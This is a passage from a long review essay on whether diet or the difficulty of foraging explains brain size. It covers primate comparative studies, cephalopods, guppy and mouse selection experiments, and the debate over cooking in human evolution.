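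A difference of 0.67 means that a lineage that had eaten leaves for all 73 million years would have a brain about half the size of one that never had, at the same body size. No lineage has eaten leaves for that long. At the same rate, 10 million years of leaf-eating would make the brain about 9 percent smaller, and about 31 million years would make it 25 percent smaller.

The standard errors, given after the ±, are about as large as the estimates. A difference of −0.67 is therefore compatible with anything from a brain 82 percent smaller to one 48 percent larger, and a difference of −0.44 with anything from 77 percent smaller to 82 percent larger. In monogamous species the estimate had the opposite sign, again with a large error.

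The better evidence for diet comes from comparing models. The best-fitting combination of variables that the team tried included leaf-eating, mating system and group size, which together explained about a third of the variation in brain size left after accounting for body size. This suggests that diet probably helps explain brain size, but its effect could be large or small.

The evidence that leaf-eaters' brains shrank is also limited. Grabowski and colleagues acknowledge that the model can estimate only differences between trends, because all the species are alive today. It therefore can't distinguish shrinking brains in leaf-eaters from growing brains in other species. The team favors shrinkage because, in its reconstruction of ancestral diets, the early ancestors of monkeys and apes ate fruit and leaf-eating arose later. That order makes the switch to leaves the change that needs explaining,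 but it doesn't show that any brain got smaller.

Before testing diet, the team also searched the family tree for sudden shifts in relative brain size, without giving the program any information about how the animals lived. They found two clear shifts, a rise near the origin of monkeys and apes and a fall in the ancestors of marmosets and tamarins. According to the reconstruction, neither lineage started or stopped eating leaves at the time. However, the team grouped eaters of fruit, insects and gum together, so the analysis would have missed a switch from insects to fruit.

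If leaf-eaters' brains did shrink, the energetic reading can explain this by the larger gut that leaves require. Grabowski and colleagues consider their results consistent with this explanation, but they also suggest that the need to find fruit may keep brains large in fruit-eating lineages, while a lineage that turned to leaves no longer needed so much brain and could put the energy into digestion. In the earlier model, where the best brain size is d/c, a move to leaves could shrink the brain by making brain tissue a greater burden (raising c) or by making cognition less valuable (lowering d). Shrinkage would therefore count against the idea that brains grew when leaf-eating ancestors discovered fruit, but it wouldn't favor either reading.

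### New World monkeys

The monkeys of Central and South America provide a useful test because their relative brain size varies more than in any other living primate group except the apes. *Dietary quality and encephalization in platyrrhine primates* (Allen and Kay, 2012) found no significant correlation between diet quality and relative brain size in these monkeys after correcting for ancestry. Muriquis (*Brachyteles*) have large brains and a low-quality diet.

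Grabowski and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the same group. In 32 species, diet and mating system together explained 93 percent of the variation in brain size that remained after accounting for body size. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model had a lot of freedom to fit the data. It estimated a separate best brain size for each of six combinations of diet and mating system, or about one for every five species.

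The effect of diet also depended on the mating system. In species where one male mates with several females, the estimated best brain size was about 75 percent smaller for leaf-eaters than for other species. That gap may not be real, because the living species with this mating system that don't eat leaves have brains far from their estimated best size. Where several males mate with several females, the estimated best size was about 17 percent larger for leaf-eaters, which is well within the margin of error.

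Muriquis eat leaves but have large brains, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a large brain requires rich food. They might have turned to leaves recently and kept the large brain of fruit-eating ancestors. But Grabowski and colleagues estimated a half-life of only 1.3 million years for brain size in New World monkeys, and at that rate an inherited brain would not stay too large for long. However, the data also allow a half-life of about 20 million years, and muriquis are only one genus.

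### Home range, diet and parts of the brain

Most datasets don't directly measure how hard food is to find. The nearest substitute is home range, because an animal that covers more ground has more places to remember. Powell and colleagues tested home range and diet together with group size, daytime or nighttime activity, and life in trees or on the ground. They ran the analysis on two compilations of field data, using the same brain volumes for both.

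Home range appeared in all seven of the best-fitting models, while group size appeared in only two. With all five variables in the equation, home range predicted brain size in both datasets, but diet did not predict it in either. Diet also became significant when the team limited the folivore category to species whose bodies are adapted for digesting leaves.

Powell and colleagues use this result against the view that group life enlarged the brain and richer food merely supplied the energy. If that were right, they argue, brain size should follow diet more closely than it follows home range. Their argument is weakened by the difference in precision between the two measures. They recorded diet only as leaf-eating or not, but home range in hectares, and a crude measure of the real cause can predict brain size less well than a finer measure of something that accompanies it. Home range also reflects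 energy needs. An animal with a large brain needs more food and may have to travel farther to get it, so a larger brain could be the reason for a larger range.

The effect is small. The team estimates that, at the same body mass, a home range ten times as large goes with a brain about 6 percent larger in one dataset and 10 percent in the other. Adding all five variables to body mass explained only about 3 more percentage points of the variation in brain size in one dataset and 2 in the other. The field data are also noisy. Estimates of home range differ about a hundredfold among baboons alone.

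Powell and colleagues do not conclude that large brains evolved for spatial memory. Species that eat fruit also tend to range widely, and total brain size combines regions that may have changed for different reasons. For example, species active by day tend to have larger visual regions and smaller regions for smell than nocturnal species, and these differences partly cancel out in the total.

Comparing brain regions separately might help distinguish the two explanations. Extra energy could support tissue anywhere in the brain, whereas finding scattered fruit should favor regions that handle memory and planning, such as the hippocampus. Grabowski and colleagues list a 2019 study of 43 primate species by Todorov and colleagues, in which hippocampus size varied with home range and group size but not with diet. In the same year, DeCasien and Higham compared 33 brain regions and found links between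 their size and both diet and social complexity, though the links differed between groups of primates. They had data on only 17 to 58 species, depending on the region.

Even a clear pattern in which brain regions are enlarged would leave the role of energy uncertain. If food had limited brain size and the diet then improved, the brain would grow wherever extra tissue was already useful. A larger hippocampus would then show that spatial memory was useful, but not whether it had become more useful or the animal had more energy to support it.

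The variety of an animal's diet may be a better sign of how hard its food is to get than the amount of fruit it eats, because a species can eat many kinds of food without any of them being rich. Chambers and colleagues found that all their best models of primate brain size, for the whole brain and for separate regions, included either diet category or dietary breadth. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* describes a study that tested self-control in 567 animals from 36 species. Species with more varied diets did better, particularly among primates, regardless of group size.

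Unlike comparisons of brain size, this evidence connects diet to cognition itself. But it doesn't show which causes which, since animals with better self-control may be able to exploit more foods. The same review describes pheasants as a poor fit for the pattern, because the birds that did worse on the tests ate a wider range of foods.

### Which change came first?

The diet should have improved before the brain grew if richer food permitted larger brains, but afterward or at the same time if brains grew for another reason and then needed more fuel. In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026), Dunbar argues that fruit fueled brains that group living had enlarged.

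One researcher mainly wanted to know whether species evolve larger bodies before larger brains. He returned to a 1999 dataset of 31 pairs of related species and compared the difference in brain size within each pair with the difference expected from body size. In pairs that had separated recently, the larger species tended to have a small brain for its body. In pairs that had separated earlier, its brain was about as large as expected, and in some monkeys and apes it was much larger.

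The correlation between a pair's age and this catching up was moderate, at 0.445. Dunbar then sorted the pairs into five clusters by their distance from a trend line and fitted a separate line to each of the four clusters with more than one pair. The average correlation rose to 0.93. This procedure will tighten the fit in almost any data, so the higher figure is weak support for a link between age and catching up.

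Dunbar tested diet separately and found a correlation of 0.415 between fruit share and relative brain size. His p value of 0.022 is one-tailed, meaning he counted only a positive relationship as evidence. A two-tailed test would give 0.044. With 24 pairs, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.70. Dunbar also found no significant difference in fruit-eating between pairs with unexpectedly large brain differences and pairs with unexpectedly small ones. A difference appeared only after he removed lemurs and their relatives, which left 18 pairs.

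The correlation with group size was stronger, at 0.612. Dunbar's path analysis favors a sequence in which larger groups select for larger brains, which in turn select for larger bodies. But the analysis includes only brain size, body size and group size, so it can't show whether fruit-eating increased before or after the brain grew, or whether it had an effect of its own. Dunbar's idea that the change in diet came later is based on earlier path analyses. Powell and colleagues had already warned that path analysis arranges correlations to fit a causal hypothesis and cannot identify the cause.

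Comparing the pairs also can't show whether diet or brain size changed first. Dunbar has estimates of when each pair separated, but his diet data come from living animals. A difference in fruit-eating could have arisen at any point since the split, before or after the difference in brain size.

Reconstructed diets of extinct species give more direct evidence of whether diet or brain size changed first. Allen and Kay report that early relatives of the New World monkeys probably had a fairly high-quality diet before their relative brain size increased. They conclude that a change in diet is unlikely to have been the main thing that allowed brains to grow in this group. These monkeys also seem not to have needed a richer diet once their brains began to grow, although Dunbar's sequence would lead us to expect that they did.

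A high-quality diet that came before brains grew is a problem for the simplest form of both explanations. If poor food had limited brain size, brains should have started growing soon after the diet improved. If the difficulty of finding good food selected for larger brains, they should also have grown early, unless the food was easy to find. Good food may have been available for some time before another change, such as in group life or how the animals foraged, led brains to grow.

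### Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish

Group life and maternal care complicate any comparison among primates, but they matter much less in cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. Many cephalopods have large brains for invertebrates, yet most live largely alone, die young and give their offspring little or no care. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava et al., 2026) compares 79 species, about a tenth of those alive today.

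A mathematical model of brain evolution provided the predictions, which were registered in advance. In the model, a larger brain uses more energy but can hold more knowledge that helps the animal survive or reproduce. Among animals that learn by trial and error instead of from one another, the model predicts larger brains in complex, calorie-rich surroundings and little or no benefit from living in groups.

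Species that live on or near the seafloor had larger brains for their body size than open-water species. The difference was 0.58 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale, with a 95 percent credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) of 0.08 to 1.07. Species found only at greater depths had smaller brains. Brains also seemed slightly smaller in schooling species, but the estimate was −0.26 with an interval of −0.60 to 0.17, so there may be no difference.

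These results suggest that a lineage can evolve a large brain without stable groups or long parental care, though both may still matter in primates. The results don't separate the effects of energy and cognitive demand, because shallow seafloor generally has more food than deep or open water and also more kinds of prey and predators to deal with.

The mathematical model also combines the two, because richer surroundings provide energy for a larger brain and make knowing how to find food more useful. To test them separately, the researchers would need one measure of available energy and another of how hard it is to obtain. They searched 3,933 papers for data on 115 variables, but had complete data on only three possible explanations: habitat, depth and sociality. They also acknowledge that larger brains may have allowed cephalopods to move into more complex habitats, rather than complex habitats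 leading to larger brains.

### How much depends on the data

Shultz and Dunbar's *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (2022) reviews 44 published studies that compare brain size with behavior, social life, ecology or life history. Much of the work on primates draws on the same two collections of brain measurements. When many researchers test many variables on the same brains, some of the correlations will be significant by chance.

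Wartel and colleagues examined how much the answer depends on which variables a researcher includes. They took six common variables and ran a regression for every possible combination, giving 63 models, with each variable appearing in 32. They did this separately for the whole brain and the neocortex, using 40 primate species and controlling for body mass and ancestry in every model.

| Variable | Models in which it predicted whole-brain size (out of 32) | Models in which it predicted neocortex size (out of 32) |
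|---|---|---|
| Share of fruit in diet | 26 | 0 |
| Lifespan | 26 | 6 |
| Number of females in group | 4 | 32 |
| Number of males in group | 2 | 0 |
| Age at female maturity | 2 | 11 |
| Rate of innovation | 0 | 0 |

The evidence for fruit in *Whatever you want* is stronger than the title suggests. In the six models where fruit failed to predict whole-brain size, the p values were no higher than 0.061, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The contrast with the neocortex is more puzzling. Dunbar might argue that fruit supplies energy for the whole brain while group life makes demands on the neocortex. But the neocortex makes up a large part of a primate's brain, so anything that strongly affected one should also affect the other. The contrast may not hold in a larger sample, since this one has only 40 species.

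Changing the data had a larger effect. When Wartel and colleagues repeated DeCasien and colleagues' 2017 comparison with updated field data, fruit no longer predicted brain size. When they kept the original field data but used different brain measurements, group size became significant and diet was not. When Powell and colleagues limited their two datasets to the same species, diet predicted brain size in one and home range predicted it in the other.

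Researchers also disagree about which brain measurements to trust. Much of the support for the social brain hypothesis comes from data that Stephan and colleagues published in 1981. When Powell and colleagues analyzed only the species in that dataset, group size featured in the best models, but it had little support in larger samples. They suspect that the choice of species favors the social brain hypothesis. Dunbar still prefers the older dataset because its brain and body weights come from the same animals. Larger datasets often combine skulls and bodies from different populations, and body size can vary by up to 50 percent within a species. His concern is reasonable, but more accurate measurements don't make the set of species more representative.

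The estimated effect of diet also depends on the statistical method. Among lemurs, lorises and tarsiers, Grabowski and colleagues' best model left diet out. In a model that allowed brains to adapt quickly, leaf-eating lowered the optimal brain size by 28 percent, but the effect disappeared when they assumed that related species stay similar for a long time.

Wartel and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't justify treating any of the hypotheses they tested as the main explanation of primate brain size. That is a fair conclusion about whether diet or social life better explains brain size. But even a more stable correlation between fruit-eating and brain size wouldn't establish whether better food supports large brains or finding it requires them, because the share of fruit in a diet reflects both how rich the food is and how hard it is to find.

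Researchers could instead score each species' food separately for richness and difficulty and put both scores into one regression, but the two tend to rise together. If their correlation across species were 0.9, the standard error of each estimate would be about 2.3 times as large as if they were unrelated, and matching the original precision would take about five times as many species. A study of 128 species would need more than 600, and by some counts there are little more than 500 living primate species. Adding a few well-studied species whose food is rich but easy to find, or poor but hard to find, would do more to separate the two effects than adding another hundred that eat ordinary fruit or leaves.

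## Breeding experiments on brain size and metabolism

Wild species that differ in diet also differ in many other ways, so comparing them never isolates the effect of food. In an artificial selection experiment, researchers breed animals chosen for a single trait and feed them all the same food. If brains, guts or learning then change over the generations, a change of diet can't be the reason.

Researchers have done this with guppies, which they bred for brain size, and with mice, which they bred for metabolic rate.

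### Guppies with larger and smaller brains

In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy* (2013), Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues started with descendants of wild fish from Trinidad. Weighing a guppy's brain means killing the fish, so they let each pair produce at least two broods first. They then calculated each parent's brain size relative to body length, instead of body mass, and added the two residuals to score the pair.

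They did this in three populations of 75 pairs. In each, the offspring of the top-scoring quarter founded a large-brained line, and the offspring of the bottom quarter founded a small-brained line. In later generations the team bred from the offspring of the 30 highest- or lowest-scoring pairs and never mated full siblings. The three replicates help rule out genetic drift, meaning chance changes in which gene variants get passed on. Drift might shrink the gut in one large-brained line, but it is unlikely to do so in all three.

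After two generations, brains in the large-brained lines were 9 percent larger in females and 7.7 percent larger in males, according to *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies*. By the fifth generation, the difference in females was 15.4 percent. Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, found 11.9 percent more neurons in the large-brained females, at about the same density.

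To test learning, the team trained fish to tell two symbols from four. They put a card on each side of the tank and gave food only on the side with the right number of symbols. Later they showed the cards without food and noted which side each fish swam to first. Large-brained females did better than small-brained females, but large-brained males had no advantage. Males may care less about food, since large-brained males learned a maze faster in *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search*, where the reward was a female.

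The biologists Healy and Rowe doubted that the symbol test measured learning. They suggested that small-brained fish might have missed the food during training, or that large-brained fish might have been hungrier or had an inborn preference for one of the cards. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* that the fish had no other food, so all of them must have eaten during training. They also found no significant preference in untrained fish from the same lines. This second answer is weaker than it sounds, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the groups differ. Showing a difference would require comparing the groups directly.

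Later experiments make a learning advantage more credible. Marhounová and colleagues list advantages for the large-brained lines in choosing mates, avoiding predators and reversal learning, in which a fish must switch its choice when the reward moves. However, *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports no effect of brain size on how 96 seventh-generation females approached a series of such reversals.

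*Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* found that large-brained females were also 13.5 percent more likely to survive in a semi-natural setting with predators, but it found no such benefit in males. This is better evidence than any from primates that a larger brain can help an animal survive, but the benefit came from avoiding predators rather than finding food.

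### What the larger brains cost

In the large-brained lines, females had guts 8 percent smaller and males had guts 20 percent smaller. These fish also had 19 percent fewer offspring, according to National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal costs of big brains*. The expensive tissue hypothesis predicts smaller guts in large-brained animals. Kotrschal told the magazine that he had found the idea hard to believe and that the finding was the experiment's biggest surprise.

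The fall in offspring looks too large to be explained by the extra energy a larger brain uses. If a guppy's brain takes 10 percent of its resting energy (a round number for illustration), a brain 9 percent larger would add 0.9 percent to the total. Having 19 percent fewer young would save the same amount only if breeding normally took about 5 percent of resting energy, which seems low for a fish that carries its young until birth. Some of the gene variants that enlarge the brain may reduce fertility or gut size for reasons unrelated to energy.

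A fish with a smaller gut could still fuel a larger brain by eating more or digesting its food better. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2015) tested both possibilities in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*. Once a day for ten days, they gave 120 adult fish more pellets than they could eat and counted what was left. Large-brained females ate an average of 46.7 pellets per meal and small-brained females 37.4. The difference was not statistically significant. But 25 percent more food would be plenty to fuel a slightly larger brain, so the experiment can't rule out that large-brained fish compensate by eating more.

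The test of digestion, which compared the energy in the food with the energy in the feces, was weaker still. Guppies produce so little feces that the researchers had to pool samples from 180 fish into 12 measurements. They found no difference in efficiency, though they admit they could have missed a small one.

The clearest new drawback of a large brain was slower growth. The team raised 72 newborns in separate tanks for ten weeks on a fixed feeding schedule. Large-brained females grew more slowly than small-brained ones, and the gap in body length was significant in the sixth week. Judging by eye from the growth curves, the researchers estimated that small-brained females could begin breeding about a week earlier. Males showed no difference, perhaps because they stay small and put less into growth. Fish that lived for two years ended up the same size regardless of brain size. Another possible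 explanation for the slower growth is that a large brain takes longer to build, however much food there is. To test this, the team proposed raising the lines on diets with different energy contents.

By letting large-brained fish breed, the researchers made a larger brain more beneficial, as a rise in d would in the earlier model, without making energy easier to get. The fish gave something up elsewhere, as the model predicts.

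So a difference in brain size can evolve without any difference in diet, if selection favors it. It is less certain that brains grew in the large-brained lines. The reported differences are between large-brained and small-brained lines, with no unselected fish for comparison, so part of the 15.4 percent could come from brains shrinking in the small-brained lines.

### Mice with faster and slower metabolisms

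Aiello told National Geographic that she was wary of extending the guppy result to other species and wanted to see similar work in mammals such as mice. Researchers at the University of Białystok in Poland had a suitable colony, although they had bred it for basal metabolic rate, not brain size. One line had a high rate for its body mass and another a low rate, and the gap between them had reached 50 percent. All the mice ate the same diet.

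*Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities* compared these lines with mice bred at random. The high-metabolism mice had larger livers, hearts and kidneys, but brain mass did not differ significantly between any of the lines. The abstract also mentions bigger guts, but the team weighed only the liver, heart, kidneys and brain for this study, so the results provide little evidence about a trade-off between brain and gut.

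The mice lived in cages with a drinking station in each corner, where a mouse had to poke its nose into an opening to reach a bottle. When the researchers put sugar water in one of two bottles, the high-metabolism mice switched to it faster than the others. They were no more active and drank no more of the sugar water, so thirst or restlessness is unlikely to explain why they switched faster. In another group, the researchers made a bottle bitter with quinine, and only the high-metabolism mice significantly cut their visits to it.

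A third test is harder to interpret. The team gave mice mild shocks in an unfamiliar cage and returned them to it the next day without shocks. The low-metabolism mice stopped freezing sooner. The researchers count this as poorer learning, but a mouse that quickly learned the cage was now safe would also stop freezing.

Experiments on slices of hippocampus gave results consistent with the drinking tests. After repeated electrical stimulation, connections between neurons strengthened more in tissue from the high-metabolism mice. In *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus*, Goncerzewicz, Bonda-Ostaszewska and colleagues (2025) examined the region under the microscope. It was the same size in all the lines, but in the high-metabolism mice it contained more cytochrome c oxidase, an enzyme that cells need to produce energy using oxygen, which suggests that their neurons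 used more energy.

These mice also had more dendritic spines, the small outgrowths where neurons receive signals, in the part of the hippocampus where most input arrives. Their neurons were more densely packed than those of the random-bred mice, but not significantly more than those of the low-metabolism mice, so neuron number alone probably doesn't explain why they learned better than the low-metabolism mice.

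The statistics are fragile because there is only one high-metabolism line and one low-metabolism line. Mice within a line share the effects of genetic drift, so examining more of them does not add independent evidence about selection. Goncerzewicz and colleagues therefore treated each line as the unit of comparison, and the difference in neuron density had a p value of 0.05. Counting each mouse separately would have given p < 0.001, which they rightly call erroneous. The overall difference in the enzyme had a p value of 0.09, although the difference varied strongly between parts of the hippocampus. For spine density and the strengthening of connections, the lines differed by more than the team estimated drift alone might have produced.

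If the results hold up, measuring brain size can fail to detect changes in both cognition and energy use. Research on harvester ants had already shown that brains of similar mass can use different amounts of energy. In the mice, higher energy use also went with better learning, with no detectable difference in brain weight.

The mice are also relevant to Martin's idea that a mother's metabolism limits the size of her offspring's brain. High-metabolism mice eat more and put more energy into their young, yet their line has not evolved larger brains. This is only weak evidence against a simple link between maternal metabolism and brain size, because mice have litters of helpless young, and Martin and Isler had found only a weak correlation in mammals of that kind.

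### Which limit was binding?

If energy had been the main limit on the guppies' brain size, breeding from large-brained parents should have had little effect on unchanged food. To the extent that brains did grow in those lines, the fish either had energy to spare or could free some by shrinking the gut and breeding less. Either way, the benefits of a larger brain had not outweighed its drawbacks until the breeders selected for it. If the difference between the lines came entirely from brains shrinking in the small-brained lines, the starting population could already have had the largest brains its energy supply allowed.

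The mouse experiment only partly tests the opposite change, more energy with no reward for a larger brain, because the high-metabolism mice used much of their energy to run larger organs and may have had no more left for the brain than other mice had. The brains of the low-metabolism line were no smaller, despite a 50 percent gap in resting energy use. Within that range, mouse brain size does not simply follow energy turnover, regardless of how the two correlate across species.

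We would expect both results if energy did not limit brain size in the laboratory, where it is least likely to do so. The guppies got flake food and brine shrimp six days a week and never faced a lean season. Guppies and mice also have small brains. An ape's brain uses a larger share of its energy, so a 15 percent increase in brain size would raise its energy needs proportionally more.

The guppy results also come from the first few generations of intense selection. Over thousands of generations, changes in other genes might reduce the early drawbacks, and a lineage could end up with a larger brain and a gut of ordinary size.

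Neither team made its animals solve a foraging problem to breed. The guppy breeders selected for brain weight itself, so their experiment supports the claim that larger brains can improve learning, but it doesn't show whether hard-to-find food would lead to larger brains. Mice that had to find hidden food might instead evolve more adaptable neurons, as the high-metabolism line seems to have done, or a better sense of smell.

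### The missing experiment

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying how rich food is and how hard it is to get, independently and over many generations. Fruit-fly researchers have varied the richness alone. *The Genomic Architecture of Adaptation to Larval Malnutrition* describes six populations raised for years on larval food with a quarter of the usual sugar, yeast and cornmeal, alongside six on the standard recipe. Fly larvae live in their food, so the poor diet was no harder to find.

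*Constitutive and Operational Variation of Learning in Foraging Predatory Mites* summarizes an experiment of this type in which flies that adapted to poor food survived better on it but learned less well. In another, flies from a low-learning line competed better than flies from a high-learning line when food was short. Learning ability thus seems to have a drawback that matters more when energy is scarce. But the flies did not face a harder foraging problem, which might have made learning more valuable.

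Making food harder to get complicates the experiment because animals that fail to get it also take in less energy. If the researchers made up the shortfall, failure would no longer reduce an animal's chances of breeding. They could avoid this problem by giving every animal the same daily ration and testing foraging separately, with a trivial reward. In half the lines, they would breed from the animals that did best at remembering or extracting hidden food, and in the other half they would choose parents at random. Each half would include lines on rich food and lines on poor food. Parents would raise as many young as they could, so that the drawbacks of a large brain could still affect the number of offspring.

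The earlier model's predictions depend on how energy limits the brain. In the table, the foraging test raises the value of cognition, d, from 10 to 12.5, and each unit of brain tissue carries a penalty of 1 unless richer food reduces it.

| Food and breeding rule | Energy never limits brain size | Poor food caps brain size at 8 | Rich food cuts the cost per unit to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor food, random breeding | 10 | 8 | 10 |
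| Rich food, random breeding | 10 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Poor food, foraging test | 12.5 | 8 | 12.5 |
| Rich food, foraging test | 12.5 | 12.5 | 15.6 |

If energy never limits brain size, only the foraging test will affect it. If poor food does limit brain size, the test will enlarge brains only in the lines on rich food, which would be direct evidence of that limit. If richer food makes brain tissue less of an energy burden, richer food and the foraging test will each enlarge the brain, and the two together will enlarge it most.

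With three replicates of each combination, the experiment would need 12 lines. It would probably take longer than the guppy work, since brain size is only one trait that could make an animal good at finding food. Before measuring anything, the researchers would have to raise a generation from every line on the same diet, because rich food might enlarge a young animal's brain without any evolution. They would also need to measure learning and the brain's energy use, or they could miss the kind of change that appeared in the mice.

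## Meat, cooking and tools in human evolution

Hunting, stone tools and cooking all gave human ancestors more energy from their food, and all of them took skill. Someone had to track and kill an antelope before it could feed a group, and cooking tubers to make them easier to digest meant digging them up and keeping a fire burning. The richness of food and the difficulty of getting it seem to have increased together in human evolution. In the earlier model, a change such as hunting would lower c or raise E, and also raise d.

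### The cooking hypothesis

Richard Wrangham of Harvard University has long argued that cooking provided the energy for larger human brains, because heat makes food easier to chew, digest and absorb. He links the change to *Homo erectus*, a species that appeared about 1.9 million years ago with smaller teeth and a larger brain than earlier hominins (humans and their extinct relatives). If he is right, raw food could not have provided enough energy for such a brain.

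Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, tried to show this by calculating how long a primate would have to eat each day. For an animal that weighs M kilograms, has N billion neurons in its brain and feeds for h hours a day, the daily budget in kilocalories is

energy needed = 70 M^0.75 + 6N

energy eaten = h × 25.352 M^0.526

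The first term, known as Kleiber's law, is a standard estimate of the energy a mammal's body uses at rest. The second is the brain's energy use, estimated at 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons. That figure comes from Herculano-Houzel's earlier work on rodents and primates, *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*. The hourly yield of raw food is based on 11 species and ranges from about 10 kilocalories for marmosets to about 335 for gorillas.

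A gorilla of 124.7 kilograms with 33.4 billion neurons needs about 2,612 kilocalories a day for its body and 200 for its brain. At the 321 kilocalories an hour calculated from the formula, it must feed for 8.8 hours a day. *Homo habilis*, an early human of about 33 kilograms with an estimated 40 billion neurons, needs 964 kilocalories a day for its body and 240 for its brain. At 160 kilocalories an hour, it must feed for about 7.5 hours a day.

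The table adds two later species. Their body masses come from *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues, 2016), which disputes the argument.

| Species | Body mass (kg) | Neurons (billions) | Body's needs (kcal per day) | Brain's needs (kcal per day) | Raw food eaten (kcal per hour) | Hours of feeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
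| Gorilla | 124.7 | 33.4 | 2,612 | 200 | 321 | 8.8 |
| *Homo habilis* | 33 | 40 | 964 | 240 | 160 | 7.5 |
| *Homo erectus* | 60 | 62 | 1,509 | 372 | 218 | 8.6 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 70 | 86 | 1,694 | 516 | 237 | 9.3 |

Great apes struggle to sustain more than about eight hours of feeding a day, although gorillas sometimes reach ten. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel conclude that *Homo erectus* and later humans probably could not have lived on a raw diet like an ape's.

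The same formulas imply a trade-off between body size and number of neurons. Doubling an animal's body mass raises its body's energy needs by 68 percent but its hourly intake by only 44 percent, so beyond a certain size a bigger body leaves less energy for the brain. On eight hours of feeding, a 24-kilogram primate could support 53 billion neurons and a 60-kilogram primate about 40 billion. At 115.5 kilograms, the body would use all the energy the animal ate. A gorilla whose brain made up 2 percent of its body mass, as a human's does, would need another 122 billion neurons and more than two extra hours of feeding.

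Cooking would raise the limit by increasing the energy gained per hour of eating. If it added an illustrative 25 percent, *Homo erectus* could feed for 6.9 hours a day instead of 8.6. Alternatively, a 60-kilogram primate that still fed for eight hours could support more than 110 billion neurons instead of 40 billion. A modest improvement in food makes a large difference to the brain because the brain gets only the energy left after the body's needs are met.

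Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel also propose that cooking freed time for social life and other demanding activities, in which extra neurons improved survival or reproduction. Kraft et al. (2021) similarly argue that the time people save by hunting, gathering and farming gives them more time to learn from one another. Cooking would then both permit a larger brain and select for one. The 2012 calculation supports only the claim that cooking permits a larger brain, because it does not measure the benefit of extra neurons.

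### How tight was the limit?

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel estimated the hourly energy intake of 11 species rather than measuring how much they ate. They estimated each species' energy needs from its body mass and divided by the hours it spends feeding. This assumes that each animal already eats as fast as it can. An ape with time to spare might eat more slowly, and the formula would then underestimate its maximum intake. The researchers also point out that their curves match the reported feeding times of baboons, chimpanzees and orangutans, but they used those same feeding times to calculate hourly intake.

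The margin is also narrow. The formula predicts 8.8 hours for the gorilla, an hour more than field workers report on average, and slightly less for *Homo erectus*. To get by on eight hours, *Homo erectus* would have needed only about 8 percent more energy from each hour of eating, and *Homo sapiens* 17 percent more. The case for an energy limit is therefore stronger for later humans than for *Homo erectus*, the species with which Wrangham's hypothesis begins.

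Karin Isler objected in National Geographic's *Why don't apes have bigger brains?* that the argument depends mainly on the gorilla, because the females of other great apes are smaller than women. Gorillas eat a lot of leaves, which could explain both their long feeding hours and their relatively small brains. Wrangham found the calculations reasonable and doubted that raw meat or marrow would have provided enough extra energy, but he agreed that the study had not accounted for differences in primate diets. The study therefore can't distinguish a species that began to cook from one that ate less fibrous plants and more meat.

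### The case against cooking

Cornélio and colleagues think that early humans could have supported their brains on five or six hours of foraging for raw food. They replace the coefficient of 70 in Kleiber's law with 103, because early humans were not at rest all day. This change alone makes little difference, since active apes must also eat more per hour than in the 2012 formula. Applying the correction to both apes and *Homo erectus* shortens the time *Homo erectus* needed to forage each day from 8.6 hours to 8.1.

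Most of the disagreement comes from how quickly early humans could get food. Cornélio and colleagues cite figures for the Hadza of Tanzania and the Bushmen of the Kalahari, who obtain 2,140 to 3,000 kilocalories in three to five hours, or roughly 430 to 1,000 an hour. At 500 kilocalories an hour, a 60-kilogram *Homo erectus* would need about 5.2 hours to meet even the higher estimate of its energy needs. But these foragers have better weapons than *Homo erectus* had, and they cook. Their foraging hours also exclude time spent eating, which the 2012 study counted. The comparison shows that a human way of life can yield far more energy than an ape's, but it doesn't show that raw food was enough.

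Cornélio and colleagues repeated part of an earlier experiment, which had found that cooking increased the energy mice got from both meat and tubers. They fed adult mice raw or roasted beef for four days. Both groups lost about 2 grams on the first day and then held steady, but the mice on cooked meat ate more. The researchers conclude that raw meat provides at least as much energy as cooked meat, perhaps because roasting melts away fat. They did not repeat the test on tubers, where cooking probably helps more.

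Ben-Dor and Barkai (2025), in *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking*, cite estimates that cooking makes starch 14 to 23 percent more digestible, protein 12.7 percent and fat 3.7 percent. They estimate an overall gain of about 8 percent for meat from large animals, which supplies about half its energy as fat. They consider this too little to justify the work of keeping a fire going, but on the 2012 figures it would be about enough to bring *Homo erectus* down to eight hours of feeding a day.

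Ben-Dor and Barkai suggest that early humans instead used fire to smoke meat and keep predators away from it. They calculate that a hippopotamus could feed 25 people for 22 days if the meat lasted. Fire would then have increased the energy people got from hunting even if they ate the meat uncooked, and using it would still have taken skill.

Cornélio and colleagues also base their case on dates. They graded 14 claims of early fire by how clearly the traces were associated with human bones or tools. The oldest strong claim, from Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel, dates from about 790,000 years ago. By then human brains had been growing for over a million years. *Homo ergaster*, which many researchers class as an early form of *Homo erectus*, appeared about 1.9 million years ago and had a brain of 800 to 880 cubic centimeters. A straight-line increase over time explained about 80 percent of the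 variation in the largest known brain size of each hominin species, and adding the evidence for fire did not improve the fit.

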